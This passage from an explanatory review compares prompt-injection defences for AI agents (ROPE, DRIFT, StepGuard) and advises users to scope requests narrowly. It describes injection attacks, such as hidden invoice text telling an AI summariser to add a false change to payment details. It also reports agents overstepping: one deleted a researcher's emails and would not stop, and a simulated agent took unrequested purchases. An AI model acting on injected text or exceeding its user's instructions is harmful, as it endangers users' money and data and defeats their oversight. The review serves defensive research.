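The router still has to interpret the request correctly. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. With three cheaper models instead, the agent completed only 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks, and attack success was between 1.6% and 5.8%. Over the 60 tasks, Opus 4.8 loosened 2 of the default rules and Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. A designer can prohibit the router from loosening any default, which reduced attack success to zero with every router but lowered task completion with the cheaper ones to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

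ROPE also held up better against adaptive attacks. When Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to rewrite injections for each defence, attack success barely changed against ROPE. Against DRIFT, it rose from 3.2% to 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini and from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B. In their earlier AutoDojo tests, attack success against DRIFT stayed at or below 11% at every grade of request, but those tests used AgentDojo and didn't include Qwen3-235B. ROPE's software rejects values from untrusted sources however an injection is worded, whereas rewording can change what a model accepts.

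*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model specifically to judge each proposed call against the request and everything that has happened so far. On average across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it reduced attack success by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 percentage points. That loss in completion is much smaller than DRIFT's or Progent's on AgentDyn, but almost a quarter of the successful attacks remained. The model also has to read the history that contains the injection, so an attacker can try to influence its judgement.

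### When the only source is untrusted

Averaged over four models, agents completed 44.2% of AgentDyn's parameter-open tasks with ROPE and 24.2% with DRIFT, the next best of the defences that kept attack success low. Action-open tasks were hard with every defence, and none of the four models completed three of the eight.

Across both benchmarks, agents with ROPE failed 215 of 411 tasks in tests without attacks. Most of these failures had other causes, but ROPE had blocked at least one call in 96 of them. In 83 of those 96, the agent needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written.

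In one such task, the user asked the agent to get an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it. The agent downloaded the genuine bill and tried to pay 1,810 to the account printed on it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared nowhere else, so the bill stayed unpaid. If an attacker had replaced the number, ROPE would have blocked that payment for the same reason.

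Allowing such values also creates a risk. With the fixed attack, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks and all the models tested. Seven of them used a sensitive value that the user had left entirely to untrusted text and that the rules didn't guard. In 21 others, the harm was in the content of a message to a permitted recipient. The remaining 23 affected only the agent's reply to the user, for example by making it recommend the attacker's hotel. ROPE doesn't check these replies because it checks only tool calls.

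Ma and colleagues point out that users can avoid the problem with delegated values by making the request more specific. For the electricity bill, the user would have to look up the supplier's account number and include it.

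## Deciding how broad a goal to give

Most users can't change an agent's defences, but they decide what to ask for and which accounts the agent can access. Developers advise them to keep the request and the access narrow. Doing so takes time and leaves some work undone, so it is worth doing only where it prevents enough harm.

### What developers advise

OpenAI tells users of its Atlas browser to avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for malicious text to influence the agent. For tasks that don't need a login, it recommends logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. The agent asks for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email, and users should check the details before agreeing. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* repeats this advice.

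OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says ChatGPT Atlas's logged-in mode best suits "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, objects that this unfairly burdens almost all users with security decisions.

Anthropic's guidance for its browser agent, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, also recommends specific prompts. It advises users to start with simple tasks on sites they trust, and to use a separate browser profile without access to their bank or medical accounts. Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts, which would probably rule out paying a bill from a bank account, even if the prompt is specific.

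*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, focuses on what the agent can reach. It uses Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow instructions in a stranger's email and send the user's messages to the stranger. The brief describes a proposal to never allow all three at once in higher-risk uses. For an email agent, that could mean reading only mail from trusted senders or sending only to approved recipients. The brief acknowledges that such limits make agents less useful.

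Little of this advice is backed by measurements. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cites an experiment in support of specific prompts. The best published evidence for them is in comparisons by Ma and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, where attacks mostly succeeded less often when requests were more specific. Logged-out mode hardly needs an experiment, since an agent can't misuse a login it doesn't have. Researchers have tested confirmation requests directly, with discouraging results.

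### Three factors in the expected loss

The advice is easier to compare if the expected loss from each item the agent reads is broken into three factors:

Expected loss = P(the item is hostile) × P(the agent acts on it, given that it is hostile) × harm the permissions allow

Trusted sites and senders lower the first factor. A specific request can lower the second and reduce the number of items the agent reads. Logged-out mode and separate profiles lower the third. A confirmation request helps only if the user rejects the bad action.

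The first factor is small on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight per million. In tests on 13 models, at most 8% of injections worked, and that was for smaller models reading plain text. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one hijack per million pages. The search matched known phrases, so it missed injections worded differently. But many of the injections it found would do a user little harm. The most common one, for example, is a request for random numbers.

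An inbox is more exposed because an attacker can choose whom to email. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that attacks using hidden text make up less than 1% of the email traffic that one security company sees. Those attacks target AI email filters, so the figure is only a rough guide for agents.

As an illustration, suppose 1% of items are hostile and the agent acts on a tenth of those. The chance of a hijack is then *p* = 0.1% per item. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one hijack among *n* items is

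P(at least one hijack) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 20 items this is about 2%, and for 500 items it is about 39%. These figures illustrate how a risk that looks negligible for one email can become serious when the user gives the agent a whole inbox. They are not estimates for any real agent.

The items' chances of hijacking the agent may not be independent. Attackers reuse text, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections found on the web. An agent that resists one copy will probably resist the others, so 50 copies add much less risk than 50 different attacks. In the extreme case that all 500 items succeed or fail together, the chance of a hijack is still only 0.1%.

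Dependence between attempts can also raise the overall risk. An attacker whose first email fails may try a different approach in the next, so that the attempts cover different weaknesses. If no two attempts would ever both succeed, the chance that at least one of 500 items succeeds rises to 50%, the maximum for an average chance of 0.1% per item. But an attacker who learns from failures can raise that average, and one email might make a later one more convincing, for example by introducing a fake supplier before the invoice arrives.

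The conclusion that risk grows with the number of items an agent reads comes from arithmetic, not from an experiment. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, includes tasks with different numbers of places where an attacker can put text. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and in which attacks fit them, so the results don't isolate the effect of reading more.

### Splitting the inbox request

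A user can replace "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" with a sequence of narrower requests.

| Step | What happens | What an attacker can no longer do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and list | The agent lists each message, its sender and what it asks for, using only tools that read | Make the agent pay, send or delete anything | Make a message look urgent or genuine, or keep another off the list |
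| Choose | The user opens the important messages and decides what to do | Decide which actions the agent takes | Deceive the user with a forged invoice |
| Act | In a new session, the user asks for each action with exact details, such as "Pay $84 to the account I used last month", with the number written out | Change the amount or the recipient | Supply a false detail that the user copies into the request |

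In the first step, the agent reads as many messages as before, so a message is about as likely to influence it. The harm is much smaller, though, because the worst the agent can do is produce a misleading list. In the third step, the agent can act but doesn't need to read the inbox. The agent therefore never has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at the same time.

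This works only if software enforces the limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. In the first step, the user should therefore disconnect the tools for paying, sending and deleting. The new session in the third step guards against instructions in the emails that are meant to take effect later.

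Attackers can still target the list itself. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes real emails analysed by the security company Barracuda. One invoice contained hidden text telling an AI summariser to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. An agent that could only read couldn't have made a payment, but an employee who trusted the summary might have paid into the wrong account. The user should therefore open the original message before paying and take the account number from an earlier payment or another source the sender can't alter.

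Splitting the request takes the user time. If the user spends three seconds on each message in the list, 20 messages take a minute and 500 take 25 minutes, before the user opens any or writes an exact request. An agent that works overnight would also have to wait until morning for the user to choose. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar problem with granting permissions one task at a time, because much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

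Some tasks will also go undone, since a user may overlook a message or decide that writing the exact request is no quicker than doing the job. Cautious agents also leave tasks undone. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. Some of its apparent resistance to attack may therefore have been a general reluctance to act.

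A user doesn't have to split every task. The agent can sort newsletters into a folder under a broad request because that is easy to undo, while payments and outgoing messages go through all three steps.

### Details that users can't foresee

One objection is that users delegate because they don't know the details in advance. Yan's study supports this. In August 2026, it had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

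One group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was working. Some spending and sending was wanted and some was not, so "allow" or "never" would sometimes have been wrong. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for reading private data, which no task required.

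Splitting the request avoids some of this difficulty because the user can see the list before supplying the details. It doesn't help when the need for a detail emerges only during the work, such as when a shop asks for a one-time password. The agent then has to stop and ask, and the user has to judge an unexpected request.

People often judge such requests poorly. A second group reviewed every action and approved 40% of the unnecessary ones. These included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless and which 88% of participants approved. Excluding that call, the group approved 32%. The group that had set rules approved 67% of the unnecessary actions it was asked about, but this rate isn't directly comparable with the second group's because people saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. People in all the groups reported feeling in control.

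The second group spent an average of 142 seconds on approvals, or about eight seconds per action, and refused about 6% of the necessary actions. The study used a short simulation with no real money at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts, or less careful after months of use.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Frequent confirmation requests may stop working because users approve them without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this alone doesn't show carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid software testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

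Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition clearly lowered the rate, but most testers missed the command even at the start, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough. If users miss attacks as often as the testers missed these commands, confirmation requests reduce the expected loss by only about 14%.

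The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to promote auto mode, an alternative in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that people using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, although more active developers may be more likely to adopt it.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to problems with approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without individual approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, such as a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue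 or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

Better permission prompts may help. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, and the people who saw all of them refused 60% of the unnecessary actions. That is far above 13.6%, though the people and tasks were also different. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about quality, not safety, but the gap suggests that people read a plan more closely than a stream of prompts. They may also read a single list of messages more closely.

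Users may still approve unnecessary actions when a model reviews them first. In Yan's third group, a model let safe-looking actions through and referred the others to the user. It flagged all seven unnecessary actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

### Whether better models make the precaution unnecessary

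If models learn to ignore nearly all injections, splitting requests will waste time. The strongest evidence that models can do this comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. The test ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and even without auto mode the average success rate was 0.09%. But attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

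The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't measure how the newer models would do against an attacker who adapts to them. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, so the uncertainty about new kinds of attack is greater.

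The best evidence against relying on models comes from Anthropic's results on a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in its original browser test succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic then replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, which succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The earlier score of zero therefore showed only that the original test had become too easy for the newest models. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". Still, Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 (17.6%), and with all the safeguards on, the attack success rate was zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.

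Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams of outside researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Making an agent resistant to injection also doesn't stop it from overreaching.

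How much a better model changes the decision depends on the other two factors. In the earlier illustration, suppose a hijack could cost the user $2,000. If each message has a 0.1% chance of causing one, a broad request covering 20 messages has an expected loss of about $40, which justifies several minutes of checking. If a better model acts on only 0.4% of hostile messages instead of 10%, the expected loss falls to about $1.60, and most people would reasonably skip the extra steps. With 500 messages, the better model's expected loss is also about $40. If the agent can only save drafts, a broad request is sensible with either model.
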